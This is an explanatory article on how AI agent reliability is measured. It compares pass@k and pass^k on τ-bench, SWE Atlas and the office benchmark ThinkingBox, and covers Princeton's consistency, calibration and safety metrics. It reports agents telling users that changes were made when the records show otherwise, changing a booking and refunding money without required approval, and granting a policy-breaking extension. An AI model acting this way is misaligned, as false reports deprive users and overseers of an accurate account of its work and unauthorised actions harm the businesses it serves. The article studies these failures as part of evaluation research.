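Models have since come close to solving the original kinds of task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* now lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 99.3%. That average leaves little room for inconsistency, since it guarantees a pass^8 of at least 94.5%. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (March 2026) reported an average of about 85% for text agents with reasoning on the older settings. This is less informative, because pass^8 could be anywhere from 27% to 85%.

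The same release added a much harder banking setting. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks that require an agent to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and products. Some tools appear only in those documents, so an agent can't use them unless it finds the right page. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents filed the dispute first because the customer had mentioned it first.

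At launch, GPT-5.2 had the best first-attempt score, 25.5%, when it searched the documents with command-line tools. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports a pass^4 of 9.3% for that agent. A few months later, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four.

Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 (the same as pass@1) gives the probability that an agent that has just succeeded at a task would succeed on three more trials of it. This probability rose from 36% to 55%, so the agents became more consistent as well as more capable. Some of the gain may come from the search tools, because GPT-5.5 could choose among several search methods. The task counts are also small, since 9.3% of 97 tasks is nine tasks and 20.6% is twenty. The highest pass^4 at launch was 13.4%, or thirteen tasks, from GPT-5.2 with a different search method and a slightly lower first-attempt score. The four-task difference between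 that result and the 9.3% result could easily be luck.

More recent models do better still. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3%, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The benchmark gives no all-attempt figures, and an average of 51.3% could mean a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a version with updated tasks and a corrected grader, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with Sierra's.

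### The dispute over pass@k

In January 2026 Marc Brooker, in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, attacked the use of any-attempt success for agents. Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, points out that a twenty-sided die has a "pass@100" of 99.4% if rolling one particular number counts as a pass. The die still succeeds only 5% of the time. With a large enough *k*, nearly anything looks good, and a person who has to try an agent ten times to get one good result will call it junk. People also give agents jobs with several steps and are satisfied only if every step works, for which Brooker considers pass^*k* a much better measure. (Different steps usually have different success rates, so pass^*k* is only a rough model of this.)

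Brooker says "mostly" because pass@*k* does make sense when the task is simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person is waiting on each attempt. Each extra attempt then adds a fixed cost, while the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. This reverses the ranking of our two imaginary agents. With three attempts and a perfect evaluator, the agent that solves every task 60% of the time succeeds on 94% of tasks, while the one that always solves the same 60% of tasks stays at 60%.

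How much retries help depends on the method for choosing among the attempts. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, on the HumanEval problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one sample. When they drew 100 samples per problem and used the unit tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%.

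A real shop couldn't use τ-bench's final-state check, which compares the database with the correct final version. If the shop already had that version, it wouldn't need the agent. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, arguing that a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

The choice of measure also affects how developers set up a model. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one. Tuning an agent for pass@100 may therefore make any single run less likely to succeed.

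### How many attempts should count?

Pass^*k* has the opposite problem to the one Brooker describes. As *k* grows, it falls towards the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, which is zero if the agent has some chance of failing each task. The table shows pass^*k* for agents with the same success rate on every task.

| Success rate on each trial | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 100 |
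|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98% | 90% |

The choice of *k* can make results misleading. At *k* = 1,000, even a good agent can have a pass^k score near zero, because it must succeed on every attempt. Random guessing can score well on pass@100, which requires only one success in 100 attempts. A pass^8 score from one benchmark also isn't comparable to a pass^4 score from another, even if the tasks are similar.

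The choice of *k* should depend on how people will use the agent. If a company runs the same reconciliation job every month and audits the books once a year, pass^12 is the chance that all twelve runs before an audit succeed. The choice also depends on which agents we want to tell apart. Eight trials clearly separate a 90% agent from a 99% one but barely separate 99% from 99.9%, and running more trials costs more money. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a benchmark that runs up to twenty attempts per task. If the agent's use doesn't suggest a particular *k*, it is better to publish the whole curve of pass^k against *k*, as Yao and colleagues did.

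When each customer comes to a business once, with a different request, a *k* above 1 may not be the right choice, because the expected number of failures depends only on the first-attempt success rate. Pass^*k* is then useful mainly for diagnosis, since a large drop from pass^1 means that many failures occur on tasks the agent sometimes completes.

### The three measures side by side

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for the same agents. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 284 software tasks, which involve answering questions about a body of code, writing tests for it, or restructuring it without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times. The last column below is pass^3 divided by pass@1, which gives the probability that an agent that succeeds on its first trial of a task also succeeds on the next two.

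| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | Chance of repeating a success twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Codex) | 37.4% | 24.3% | 65% |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 34.9% | 22.9% | 66% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 25.2% | 13.9% | 55% |

Sonnet 4.6 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than six points on a single attempt, but the two are almost level on pass^3, which counts only tasks solved in all three trials. Scores on pass@3, which counts tasks solved in at least one trial, are two to three times as high as pass^3. For GPT-5.4, tasks with mixed results contribute 14.3 points to pass@1. These tasks make up 21% of the total if the agent solved each one twice in three trials, or 43% if it solved each one once, which puts its pass@3 between 51% and 72%. GPT-5.4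 therefore solved more than half of the tasks at least once, but fewer than a third in all three trials.

Some failures on SWE Atlas were systematic. In one restructuring task, Sonnet 4.6 had to make a program reuse a stored result the second time it received the same request. Its version ran everything again instead and failed the same hidden test on all three trials. Some of the variation between trials may come from the grading, because a language model judges each solution against a checklist and one missed essential item fails the task. This effect is probably small, since all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of the checklist items when the team graded 30 answers five times each.

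Agents can rank in a different order depending on the measure. In CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers assistants for car drivers, GPT-5.2 has the highest pass@1, at 0.68 against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. On pass^3, Opus leads by 0.58 to 0.53. The 0.01 difference in pass@1 is too small to mean much, but a reader who saw only pass@1 would miss the larger gap in consistency.

### Faulty tasks

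An all-attempt score is reliable only if the tasks are sound. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, by researchers at Princeton University, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having errors. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. Some tasks are ambiguous, and some refer to dates in the past, which makes the requested action impossible. The best score was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones, which are covered in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

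If no agent could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score on the full set would be 52%. The best agent scored higher, so it must have passed some faulty tasks. Where the answer key contradicts the policy, an agent passes by breaking the rules the benchmark is supposed to test.

If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the policy fails every time. This lowers pass@1 and pass^*k* by the same amount and looks like a lack of ability. If a task is ambiguous, an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, which looks like unreliability.

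Sierra corrected tasks in all three older settings for the March 2026 release, using an audit by Amazon and suggestions from other users, including Anthropic, so scores from before and after the release are not comparable. In December 2025, Princeton removed one scaffold's results from an older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the worked examples the scaffold gave to the agent included tasks from the test. Every remaining entry on that leaderboard comes from a single run, which is not enough to estimate pass^*k*.

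### The simulated user as part of the test

Because *p* depends on the simulated user as well as the agent, the simulated user's mistakes count against the agent. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and found that four went wrong because of a typo or an ambiguity in the user's instructions, which they then fixed.

It isn't always clear what should count as the user's mistake. In another shop task, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one that ran on an AC adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the simulated user accepted it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues suggest this is fair, because real customers do the same and an agent has to cope with them. The argument is weaker when the simulated user invents a detail or contradicts its own instructions, since no agent could then reach the required final state.

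Shi and colleagues measured how often the simulated user makes such errors in the banking tasks. Two people with customer service experience read 194 conversations and found four in which the simulated user made an error serious enough to prevent success. That is only 2% of conversations, but the effect grows when an agent must succeed on every attempt. If every such error caused a failure and the errors fell evenly across tasks, an agent that never made a mistake would score 98% on pass^1, 92% on pass^4 and 85% on pass^8.

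## ThinkingBox: twenty attempts at each of 507 office tasks

Running each task 20 times shows differences between agents that their average success rates don't. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, the benchmark that Kundu describes, has 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or extending the deadline for an insurance payment. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on it, with 10,140 trials per model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded on nearly the same share of trials, 66.5% and 65.4%. But Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on all 20 trials, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

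### How the benchmark works

The tasks take place at five fictional organisations. At each one, the agent has tools for reading and changing records and a written policy that limits what it may do. The last column gives the average success rate of 14 models.

| Setting | Tasks | Tools | Policy length (words) | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 98 | 33 | 945 | 58.8% |
| Hotel bookings | 104 | 38 | 3,684 | 39.6% |
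| Car insurance | 100 | 33 | 2,471 | 33.2% |
| IT support inside a bank | 104 | 32 | 3,392 | 37.4% |
| IT and HR support inside a consulting firm | 101 | 27 | 1,747 | 36.2% |

An agent can score well in one setting and poorly in another. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of trials in the shop but only 8.3% in car insurance.

Every trial runs in an isolated session. The software starts fresh copies of the servers that hold the records, loads the same initial data, runs the agent, collects the final records and shuts the servers down. Without this reset, a refund from one trial could still be in the database when the next trial began.

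GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer or employee. It opens with the same request on every trial and can then send at most ten more messages, whose wording varies from trial to trial, as in τ-bench. It also has private facts, such as a booking reference, which it should reveal only when the agent asks.

A final-state check covers the whole database, so a wrong value, a missing record or an extra record fails the trial. On 30 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message. The agent has to pass every check.

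### A booking the agent never changed

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the checks using the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the preference to the booking and mark the ticket as solved by a completed modification. It must also tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

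In the failure Microsoft describes, the agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and tells the traveller that it has added the request, but the list of special requests is still empty. Someone reading the conversation would see nothing wrong, and the traveller would find out at check-in.

Li and colleagues also print a successful run of this task by GPT-5.4. The agent searched the policy, asked for the booking reference and email address, and found the traveller's existing ticket from the day before. It then added "quiet room" to the booking and closed the ticket. If it had opened a second ticket for the same request, the check would have found an extra record and failed the trial.

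Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes the opposite mistake, an agent making a change it should not have made. A traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 trials, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and closed the ticket. It truthfully told the traveller the change was done, but it had broken company policy.

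### Finding a solution and repeating it

The table divides the 507 tasks into those an agent never passed, those it passed on only some trials, and those it passed on all 20. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's later work. The summary doesn't give the other two counts for that model.

| Agent's model | Successful trials | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
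|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | – | – | 241 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 show the greatest contrast, though their first-attempt success rates are within a percentage point of each other. Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 68 every time. Astra solved 360 at least once and 231 every time. On tasks with mixed results, both succeeded in about half the trials. The main difference is that Kimi-K3 had mixed results on three times as many tasks.

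About 70% of Astra's failed trials were on tasks it never solved, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. Retries would therefore help Kimi-K3 much more, provided something could recognise the successful attempt and undo the effects of the others.

Astra failed all twenty trials on 147 tasks. Faulty tasks can't explain most of these failures, because Kimi-K3 failed every trial on only 31 tasks and so solved at least 116 of the 147 at least once. An agent would fail a task every time if it always misread the same policy rule or always left out the same step.

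To measure uncertainty in the averages, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew 507 tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and kept all 20 results for each drawn task together as a cluster. The 95% intervals were 62.8% to 70.2% for Opus 5 and 62.2% to 68.5% for GPT-5.4, so the order of their averages could easily be luck. But the number of tasks they completed in all 20 attempts differed by 113, which is much too large a gap to be luck.

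Office work seems to produce far more inconsistency than short programming problems do. Li and colleagues used the same software to run HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. GPT-5.4 solved 97.0% of the problems at least once in five trials and 88.4% on all five. It solved 91.1% of the office tasks at least once in 20 trials and 25.2% on all 20. The comparison is rough because succeeding on all 20 trials is harder than succeeding on all five. Even so, GPT-5.4 had mixed results on nearly two-thirds of the office tasks and on fewer than one in ten programming problems.

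### Two figures for Kimi-K3

For the same trials, Li and colleagues report that Kimi-K3 has an all-attempt success rate, or pass^20, of 17.60%, while PyTorchKR reports 13.41%. The 13.41% figure is the share of tasks that Kimi-K3 passed on all 20 attempts, 68 out of 507. The unbiased formula from τ-bench gives the same result, since there is only one way to choose 20 trials out of 20.

Li and colleagues got the higher figure with the shortcut that overestimates pass^*k*, which raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, instead of 0. They preferred this version because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

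The choice matters when comparing models. The abstract of *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares 17.60% for Kimi-K3 with 47.53% for Opus 5, but it seems to use a different method for each, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Opus 5 figure is exactly 241 out of 507, the share of tasks it passed every time. Opus 5 also averaged about 12 successes in 20 attempts on the 160 tasks with mixed results. Some of those tasks almost certainly had 18 or 19 successes, which would have pushed the higher estimate above 47.53%. The share of tasks passed every time is 47.5% for Opus 5 and 13.4% for Kimi-K3.

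### Failures that looked like successes

Li and colleagues checked how many failed trials would have looked complete to a less careful grader. The 12 models failed 79,853 of their 121,680 trials. Each row of the table adds a condition to the row above it.

| Sign of completion | Failed trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The last message contained a completion marker and no question | 67,763 | 84.9% |
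| The agent had also called a tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

The last row is only a proxy for the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success, because the three conditions don't test whether anything in the message is false. The agent's instructions told it to add the marker when it delivered a final answer or politely ended the conversation, so an honest report of a problem could also include the marker.

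One insurance task shows how the proxy can overcount. A customer wanted more time to pay $210 but had already received two extensions in the past 12 months, the most the policy allowed. The agent saw this, granted a third extension and accurately told the customer that the account now showed three. The trial meets all three conditions, even though the agent's mistake was breaking the policy, not misreporting what it had done.

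The proxy can also miss a false claim. In one bank task, an employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to add the new access, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had another kind of access. The agent should have removed the old access first. Instead, it told the employee it had updated the access, then ended the conversation. This trial is not among the 67.2% because the last tool response was an error.

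The records show more directly what went wrong. A trial can appear in several rows.

| Problem in the final records | Failed trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value in a field | 61,973 | 77.6% |
| The wrong number of records or items | 45,510 | 57.0% |
| An extra change that the task did not call for | 34,575 | 43.3% |
| A required change missing | 20,250 | 25.4% |

Unwanted changes were therefore more common than missing ones. This matters because a business may be able to finish an incomplete job, but it has to notice an unwanted refund or grant of access and then reverse it.

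Li and colleagues also sorted failures by what happened during the trial. Across 14 models, an average of 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition from which the agent did not recover. In another 10.3%, the tools worked but the agent made the wrong change. The remaining failures were incomplete answers to the user (7.0%) and trials in which the agent never attempted a required change (2.9%).

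These percentages depend on the order of the sorting rules. The rule for tool errors came first, so a trial with both a tool error and a separate policy mistake counted only as a tool error. Unresolved tool errors appeared in 79.9% of failed trials, but fixing those errors might not turn all of those trials into successes.

### The cheapest success and the cheapest perfect record

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of each model's 10,140 trials from the amount of text it processed and public prices on 20 September 2026. They then divided that cost by the number of successful trials and, separately, by the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts. Opus 5's trials cost an estimated $3,206, or $0.475 for each of its 6,743 successful trials and $13.30 for each of the 241 tasks it passed every time.

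| Agent's model | Cost per successful trial | Rank | Cost per task passed 20 times | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.127 | 1 | $9.76 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.131 | 2 | $6.80 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $0.142 | 3 | $33.98 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | $0.242 | 6 | $20.68 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.291 | 8 | $7.45 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.475 | 12 | $13.30 | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol costs the least per success, but GPT-5.4 and Astra cost less than it does per task passed on all twenty attempts. Kimi-K2.6 drops from third place on the first measure to ninth on the second because it passed only 16 tasks on all twenty attempts.

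The cost per perfect record is the total cost of this test divided by the number of tasks with perfect results. It isn't the price of doing a task reliably in future, and it depends on the number of trials. Running forty trials per task would roughly double the total cost, while the number of perfect records could only stay the same or fall.

Neither figure includes the cost of failures, which may be much higher than the cost of running the model. Opus 5 cost about 23 cents more per trial than GPT-5.4 and succeeded about 1.1 percentage points more often. On those averages, the extra expense is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about $20. The success rates are too close to set that threshold precisely, and the calculation assumes that each agent receives every kind of task. If a company gave each agent only the tasks it had completed successfully in every trial, it could give Opus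 5 nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4.

### Training on the final-state check

The check that grades a trial can also serve as a reward for training. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.8-27B, the model that had changed the hotel booking without approval, through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the choices from its successful attempts.

During training with GRPO, the model makes eight attempts at each task, and the final-state check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then reinforces attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages those that scored below it. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the comparison provides no training signal.

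The team therefore looked for training tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded. It ran the untrained model on a larger collection of tasks, estimated its success rate on each, and kept 187 with estimated rates between about 8% and 90%. None was among the 507 test tasks. After 50 training steps, the team tested the model on the full benchmark again.

| Result on the 507 test tasks | Before training | After training |
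|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Always passed | 38 | 107 |
| Sometimes passed | 415 | 339 |
| Never passed | 54 | 61 |

The number of tasks solved on all 20 trials almost tripled, while the number solved at least once fell from 453 to 446. On the hotel task, the trained model did not change the booking or payments in any of the 20 trials, but it got every record right in only 19.

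The team thinks training concentrated the model on approaches that already worked and may have removed some rarer ones. PyTorchKR connects this to earlier research on reasoning tasks, in which trained models beat the original model when each had a few attempts but lost to it when each had many. In ThinkingBox, the evidence that training removed solutions is weak. Luck could not explain the rise of 69 perfect records, but it could easily explain the fall of seven in tasks solved at least once, because a task with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of producing no successes in 20 trials.

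After training, this 27-billion-parameter model had 107 perfect records, compared with 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though its average was slightly lower. Its average was higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but it had fewer than half as many perfect records.

It is uncertain how far the improvement would carry over to different work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft described the test tasks in its announcement as coming from different domains than the training tasks, but according to the instructions published with the code, both involve the same kinds of workflow. Outsiders can't resolve this by comparing the tasks, because Microsoft has released 39 examples but not the 187 tasks it used for training.

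### What could make the results misleading

ThinkingBox bases its tasks on confidential support cases but uses invented people and records. It doesn't claim that the tasks are a representative sample of office work. It also excludes tasks with more than one defensible outcome, because a final-state check needs a single correct answer. Real employees have to deal with such cases, and an agent might handle them less consistently.

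On 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks do not cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that correctly cancels an order but tells the customer it is still on its way would pass. The success rates therefore measure whether the agent got the records right, and they overstate how often it would satisfy a user who also needs a correct explanation.

The simulated user is easier to deal with than many real people. It doesn't deliberately misremember facts, change its mind or lose patience, but it does sometimes invent things. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged replies and agreed with about half of the flags. They found no problems in 60 unflagged replies.

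Flags appeared on 1.7% of replies to Opus 5 and 10.4% of replies to GPT-5.4, so invented answers might explain a little of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. The human reviewers did not test the rates for individual agents, and each of these two rates is based on only about 500 replies.

Repeated trials also can't reveal a problem that affects all of them, because the results would still look consistent. Microsoft's August post reported a 37.9% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, while the revised paper reports 32.1%. With 10,140 trials of the same tasks in each test, chance alone would rarely move the average by more than about one point. Something else probably changed between the tests, such as the tasks, the settings or the model behind the service. An error in any of these would be the same on all 20 trials of a task.

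An agent that passes a task on all 20 trials may still fail it on the next, because some perfect records are partly luck. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 100 tasks on any one trial, it would pass about 36 of them on all 20 trials, but it would still have a 5% chance of failing each of those 36 on the next trial.

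## The Princeton study: consistency and other measures beyond the success rate

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures that can pick up differences between agents with the same success rate. For example, two agents might each fail one task in ten, but one reports low confidence whenever it fails, while the other is always certain. One might occasionally misfile a document, while the other deletes it. Few people would consider these agents equally reliable. The Princeton University team released the paper in February 2026 and revised it for the machine-learning conference ICML.

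The team grouped the measures under four headings taken from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers have long had to look beyond average performance. Aviation, for example, has a target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

| Heading | Question | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing on every trial? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
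| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm |

Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet work for agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and nobody can list the requests an agent will receive. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan instead use accuracy (the average success rate) to describe how often an agent fails, and reliability to describe the nature of its failures.

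### How the team ran the tests

The revised paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it includes none of the newer models tested on ThinkingBox, such as GPT-6 Astra. Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. GAIA questions require searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps, and each has one short correct answer.

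According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. It had GPT-4o reword the requests in the style of a hurried user, so that a question about Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" It changed the format of data and tool names, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. It also made tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors. The robustness score for each disturbance is the success rate under that disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1.

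The fault rate was 20%, but most of those faults probably never reached the agent. In the published pseudocode, the software around a tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) return an error.

After each trial, the team showed the agent the record of its work and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the result was correct. The team also used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules.

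### Outcome consistency

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated trials of a task give the same result. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of trials that succeed on a task, the score for that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

| Successes in five trials | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

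A task the agent always fails gets the same outcome consistency score as one it always completes. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time. Each of those 378 tasks would score 1, giving Astra an outcome consistency of at least 0.75. All-attempt success counts only the 231. The argument for crediting consistent failure is that a company can find those tasks and send them to a person.

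With only five trials, the score is too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five trials can't split evenly, and occasionally all five agree by luck. The chance of a 5–0 split in either direction is 6.25%, of a 4–1 split 31.25% and of a 3–2 split 62.5%, so the average score is

$$0.0625 \times 1 + 0.3125 \times 0.36 + 0.625 \times 0.04 = 0.2$$

In general, for a task with success rate *p* and *K* trials, the expected score is

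$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

If *S* is the score measured over *K* trials, $(KS-1)/(K-1)$ removes the bias. A score of 0.60 from five trials becomes 0.50. The correction doesn't change the ranking of agents that all had the same number of trials.

The number of trials per task is less certain than it looks. The team publishes its latest results on an online dashboard, where Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5%. That fits 62 successes in 78 trials, or three trials of each of the 26 tasks. Five trials of each would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. The outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three trials exactly, if GPT-5.5 had the same result every time on 21 of the tasks.

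The same calculation gives 20 tasks for Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 19 for its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded on only 20.5% of trials, so most of its consistency came from repeated failure. A difference of one or two tasks is too small to rank these three agents on consistency. With three trials, the bias is also larger, and an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.33 on average.

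### An error in the first version

The February version of the paper calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* gives the old formula, which divided the variance of a task's results by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the task's success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. The team used the *sample variance*, which divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K*, the number of trials. For pass-or-fail results, the sample variance is always $K/(K-1)$ times $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. With five trials, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded three times or four. Each of these tasks scored −0.25, which the software raised to 0.

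Four readers independently reported the mistake. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the fix as a switch to the *population variance*, which divides by *K*. But this alone would still have given every mixed task a score of 0, because the population variance is equal to $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have:

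$$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{0.25} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

### Actions and resources

*Trajectory consistency* compares what the agent did on different successful trials. One score compares how often each type of action occurred. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, much as Yagubyan did. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests on the next. The first score is a perfect 1, and the second is 0.5 because two of the four steps need to change.

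Averaged over the two benchmarks, agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for consistency in the types of action they took, and between 0.58 and 0.78 for consistency in the order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order in which they take them. This variation makes an agent's work harder to audit even when the result is right.

*Resource consistency* measures how much the cost, running time and number of actions vary. For each resource, the team divides the standard deviation by the average. They then average these ratios and convert the result, $x$, to a score of $e^{-x}$. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, which correspond to typical variations of about 17% and 49%. A company would find the GAIA work much harder to budget for.

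### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The three measures of confidence are easiest to see with an example. Here an agent attempts six tasks and states its confidence after each.

| Task | Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success | 0.01 |
| B | 90% | Success | 0.01 |
| C | 90% | Failure | 0.81 |
| D | 60% | Success | 0.16 |
| E | 60% | Failure | 0.36 |
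| F | 30% | Failure | 0.09 |

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. At 90% confidence the agent succeeded on two tasks out of three, a gap of 0.233. At 60% it succeeded on one of two, a gap of 0.1, and at 30% it failed its only task, a gap of 0.3. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average gap is 0.2. Subtracting it from 1 gives a calibration score of 0.80. (With real data, the team first sorts confidences into ten equal ranges.)

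*Discrimination* measures how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. Three successes and three failures make nine pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in five pairs, the failure has it in one, and three are ties, which each count as half. The score is therefore 6.5/9, or 0.72. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5 on average. Statisticians call this measure AUROC, for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".

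The *Brier score* covers both properties. It takes the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The squared differences in the table average 0.24, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.76.

The next table compares this agent with two others that have the same successes and failures but never vary their confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
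|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Always 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Always 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which results to check. Its Brier score is still close to that of the agent in the example, which gives useful warnings.

If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration and Brier scores both equal its success rate. When its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, both scores rise from 0.50 to 0.80, although the user learns no more from its confidence than before.

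### Compliance and harm

The *compliance* score is the share of trials in which the agent broke none of a set of rules. On τ-bench, the rules cover charging and refunding the right amounts, checking the customer's identity, making only authorised changes and resisting pressure to bend policy. An agent can break a rule without doing damage, for instance by changing a booking for the right customer without checking who they are.

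The *harm* score covers only trials with a violation. Each gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation, and the score is 1 minus the average. The safety score then combines how often violations happen with how bad they are:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - (1 - \text{compliance}) \times (1 - \text{harm})$$

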